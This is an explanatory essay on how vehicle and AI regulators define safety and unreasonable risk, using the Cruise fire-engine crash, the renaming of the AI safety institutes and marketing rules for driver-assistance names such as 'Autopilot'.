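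| After release | Defect investigations and recalls | Monitoring, with power to suspend or withdraw approval | Continuous monitoring and reporting |

A company can't satisfy the UN test just by showing that its system is safer than the average driver, an average that includes drunk drivers. Good driving in ordinary situations isn't enough either if the system poses an unreasonable risk elsewhere. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have outside audits of how they manage safety over a system's whole life, and must show that their simulations are credible.

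The words "competent and careful" still leave much to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises explanatory text that Britain proposed in May 2026. Under that text, manufacturers should explain how they apply the phrase. They might compare the system with a model of a reference driver, or list the behaviour expected of a good driver and test for it. A related proposal in the same document would clarify that no approach is presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine several. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same test by different measures, and a buyer who wants to compare them would have to read both explanations.

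### One crash under the three tests

In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its lights, siren and horn on. The collision injured the robotaxi's passenger. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the robotaxi failed to give way as the road rules required.

Under federal law, the regulator, NHTSA, would ask whether the crash revealed a defect that posed an unreasonable risk. It usually looks for a pattern, so one crash might not lead to a recall, especially if a building had hidden the fire engine. But if investigators found that the software routinely failed to respond to sirens until the emergency vehicle was in view, they could treat that as a defect. A good overall crash record probably wouldn't protect the company. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA has not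 historically compared a vehicle's net risk with that of human driving in these decisions.

The next day, without waiting for a pattern, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated. The department acted under state permit rules, so a company that has passed the federal test, or at least not yet failed it, can still lose permission to run half its cars.

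In Britain an investigator would ask how a careful and competent driver would have behaved. This is hard to answer because it depends on what the imagined driver notices. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h and a building hides the fire engine until the robotaxi is 20 metres from its path. Both the robotaxi and the human driver can brake at 7 m/s².

| | Speed when the fire engine comes into view | Time to react | Result |
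|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 40 km/h | 1.2 s | Still doing about 20 km/h when it reaches the fire engine's path |
| Human driver who reacts only to what is visible | 40 km/h | 1.5 s | Still doing about 32 km/h |
| Human driver who heard the siren and slowed down | 20 km/h | 1.5 s | Stops with more than 9 metres to spare |

The robotaxi does better than a driver who only looks, because it reacts faster, but much worse than a driver who also listens. A manufacturer that chose the sight-only driver as its reference could report that its vehicle outperformed a human in this crash. Most people would expect a careful driver to slow down when they hear a siren, so a regulator should ask what the reference driver is assumed to hear before looking at any results.

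Even if the robotaxi drove worse than a careful person here, it could still be fit for approval in Britain. The safety principles concern a level of safety, which a fleet can reach overall despite some mistakes that a good driver would have avoided. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, which are roughly acts that would be offences if a person were driving. The regulator can sanction the company responsible for the vehicle's driving for an individual infraction, without first showing that the whole fleet has fallen below the standard.

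Under UN Regulation 185, an authority would compare the crash with the safety case the manufacturer submitted. If the case covered an emergency vehicle that the car could hear but not see, the crash is evidence against that part of the argument. If it didn't, the manufacturer has found a gap and must show that the remaining risk is still reasonable. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The quality of the outcome will therefore depend heavily on how well authorities can read a safety case.

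The UN rules also cover some incidents without a collision. They address "unreasonable disruption to traffic", which could apply to a line of stranded robotaxis without proof that the blockage caused an injury. A strict reading of this phrase could have made ordinary driving a violation, so Britain revised the guidance in April 2026 to make clear that a vehicle may still join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even though other drivers have to adjust (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

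### Why standards keep narrow and inherited definitions

A company that has to comply with a standard gains little from interpreting its terms broadly. Suppose two robotaxi companies seek the same certificate. One takes "harm" to mean injuries from its own vehicles' crashes. The other also includes harm from ambulances its vehicles delay, spends £3 million studying those delays, and finds problems that will cost more to fix. If the assessor accepts both interpretations, both companies get the same certificate, but the second launches later and has a list of known problems that may be used against it in court.

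A team may limit its analysis to what the standard mentions without acting in bad faith. Engineers have limited budgets, and a manager can reasonably ask why they are analysing anything else. A company also benefits if readers take "safe" in the widest sense in an advertisement and in the narrowest sense in a compliance document. The same firm may use both readings without anyone there noticing the difference.

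The evidence for this incentive is mostly indirect. Koopman and Widen infer it from how companies behave, and some companies read their terms broadly, as Waymo does with "absence of unreasonable risk". The campaign over the AI Act is more direct evidence that firms care about the scope of a definition when duties depend on it, though the firms' complaint about paying twice for overlapping checks may be sincere.

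Committees have their own reasons to keep the definitions they inherit. ISO 21448 took its definitions of "safety" and "risk" from ISO 26262, and UL 4600's terms were intended to be compatible with both. Koopman and Widen report that other automotive safety standards then in development planned to adopt the ISO 26262 terms, at least in part. If a supplier has 200 hazard analyses that count only injuries to people, and a committee adds damage to property, the supplier has to reopen them all. At two days each, that would take 400 working days. The suppliers who would have to do this work often have representatives on the committee.

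Old terms also become part of the tools people work with. Zhao cites the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how the classifications used in workflows affect what organisations notice and record. For example, the English titles of three Chinese vehicle standards contain "cybersecurity", but the Chinese titles use a term meaning "information security". An engineer who searches for one concept may miss documents filed under the other. Renaming the standards would break references in contracts, textbooks and other standards.

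This conservatism lets a carmaker use a brake supplier's analysis from 2019, because both still mean the same thing by "harm". If every committee improved the definition in its own way, that analysis would have to be translated each time it passed between companies, and mistakes in translation can be dangerous too. It is usually better to leave the definition alone and add a new term for the harms it omits. A standard could keep "harm" for injuries and require a separate analysis of "service obstruction", which would cover the fire engines without reopening the 200 analyses.

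### Renaming the safety institutes

Governments can change a word faster than committees can. According to Zhao, Britain announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and announced on 14 February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also set up a joint team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

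Much of the work stayed the same, and the technology secretary said so at the time. The institute had tested models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities under its old name. If security means protection against people who intend harm, the new name describes that work better than "safety" did. The new name is a poorer fit for the institute's research on keeping control of advanced AI, because a system that escapes its developers' control could be dangerous even if nobody meant it to be. The institute has continued that research, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research.

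In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also received tasks that would have fitted the old name badly, including assessing foreign AI systems for backdoors and covert influence, comparing American and rival capabilities, and opposing what the department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change partly as a rejection of regulation imposed under cover of national security.

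Both governments kept testing AI for weapons-related abilities after renaming their institutes, but harms such as discrimination lost official attention. The task lists therefore changed less than the new names might suggest to someone who took them to mean that work on AI safety had stopped, though the American change of purpose was larger. Whether or not an institute has "safety" in its name, its tasks and published tests are a better guide to which dangers the government is examining.

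In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over the word "safety" and changed its meaning. They begin with risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will accept. Cold War risk analysis for nuclear systems helped to establish thresholds that defence and other safety-critical systems still have to meet. No government or international body has agreed on comparable thresholds for AI.

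According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers have filled that gap themselves. They justify accepting more risk by pointing to an arms race with other countries and to speculative threats to human existence. They also replace the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and argue that, as a result, armed forces may adopt general-purpose models that meet lower standards than their other equipment, and that people with no democratic mandate end up deciding how much risk to human life is acceptable.

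The developer of a model that helps soldiers identify targets might report that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and call it safe on that basis. An officer needs to know how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a military truck at night, and what happens next if it does. The refusal rate is not evidence about either. The developer's argument is convincing because "safe" can refer to both dangers, so readers take a test of one as evidence about the other.

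The broader accusation is harder to establish. AI companies and AI safety organisations don't all want the same thing, and some safety organisations have campaigned to slow development. Older thresholds also suit systems whose failures engineers can define and count, so they are easier to apply to target identification than to a model that drafts intelligence reports, where two experts may disagree about whether a summary is wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West can reply that the armed forces shouldn't use a model for a critical task until someone can define its failures. That seems right for weapons but less obviously right for drafting reports.

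The American government removed "safety" from the institute's name and continued to promote rapid adoption of AI, which is some evidence that developers and officials don't need the word to accept more risk. A clearer definition would make weak evidence easier to spot, but it wouldn't force a defence ministry to demand better evidence.

### "Autopilot" and other product names

Product names reach many more people than safety cases do. In a survey published in 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five driver-assistance systems, identified by name but not by carmaker. All five required the driver to stay attentive. When asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". About 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot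 on, twice the share for the other systems.

Because the participants had little other information, the differences probably come from the names or from what people had already heard about the systems. The survey can't separate the two, and Tesla's Autopilot was already famous. The survey also measured opinions rather than driving. In a later IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used such systems, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Super Cruise has the least suggestive name of the three but allows hands-free driving, so a system's design may influence its owners more than its name does.

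The specialist meaning of "safe" doesn't help readers who have never learned it, and the same is true of Tesla's "Autopilot". Defenders of the name correctly point out that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't replace the pilots, but most Tesla buyers aren't pilots and may not know this.

Since 2023, California law has forbidden carmakers and dealers to name or market a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive autonomously. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already brought a case against Tesla in 2022 under older advertising rules. In December 2025 it announced that an administrative judge had found both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department instead gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and in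 February 2026 it said that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had by then renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Adding "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving" helps, but the two terms still conflict. If a person has to supervise the car at every moment, it isn't fully driving itself as most buyers would understand the phrase. "Supervised driving assistance" would be duller but easier to interpret.

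China's industry ministry met carmakers in April 2025, a few weeks after three people died in a crash involving a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on shortly before. According to press reports, the ministry told the carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver-assistance systems, and to write "combined driver assistance" and state the level of automation instead. This gives companies much less room to argue than California's rule, since anyone can check an advertisement for a forbidden term.

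A list of terms is also easier to evade. If the list contains "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", a company can invent "Effortless Journey" and show a driver reading a newspaper. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act deals with this by combining a list with a broader offence. Ministers can reserve particular terms for vehicles officially authorised as self-driving, and in 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect. The Act also prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, so the newspaper advertisement could be an offence even if "Effortless Journey" is on no list.

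Marketing can have consequences beyond advertising law. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, promotional material is part of the evidence for an AI system's intended purpose. A company that advertises a feature as preventing collisions will find it hard to convince an EU authority that the feature exists only for comfort.

### The case for flexible legal words

Lawyers have good reasons to resist putting precise terms in every law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. The people who wrote it may never have thought about skates, and a longer definition that included or excluded them would leave the same uncertainty about the next thing they hadn't thought of. Somebody has to decide such cases with the purpose of the rule in mind.

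The term "unreasonable risk" is flexible enough to cover hazards that lawmakers did not foresee. The American legislators of 1966 had no idea that a computer might be programmed to roll through stop signs, but the regulator could use their wording to deal with Tesla's software without waiting for a new law. If they had listed only the defects they knew about, such as weak brakes and faulty steering, a company could have argued that software working as its designers intended had no defect. Courts have also avoided tying the term too closely to the number of victims. In 1977 a federal appeals court found an unreasonable risk in Cadillacs whose steering arms could break, even though the arms tended to fail at low speeds, where serious injuries are less likely.

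The EU's failure test is useful for the same reason. The Omnibus made "safety function" more precise by tying it to the provider's stated purpose. That definition alone would not have covered the AI that times a lift's doors. The failure test does, because it covers any system whose failure endangers someone, including systems that nobody has invented yet.

Flexible wording has drawbacks. A company that wants to obey the law can't always tell beforehand what a regulator will find unreasonable, so it may either drop a useful product or risk breaking the law. The public may have to wait for protection until there have been enough incidents for a regulator to act. Flexible words work best when someone independent interprets them and gives reasons, as a court does. When the company that wants to sell the vehicle decides what "unreasonable" means, the flexibility mostly helps the company.

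Legislators can keep the broad term and still require precision from the people who rely on it. A law might forbid unreasonable risk and also require each robotaxi company to state what its cars do when they detect a siren, how quickly they do it and how the company tested this. A company whose cars fail to meet the stated time has broken a specific commitment. The regulator can use the broad term if the cars meet that time but still endanger people in a way nobody expected. The proposed UN guidance is a modest step in this direction, since manufacturers may choose how to apply "competent and careful" but should explain their choice.
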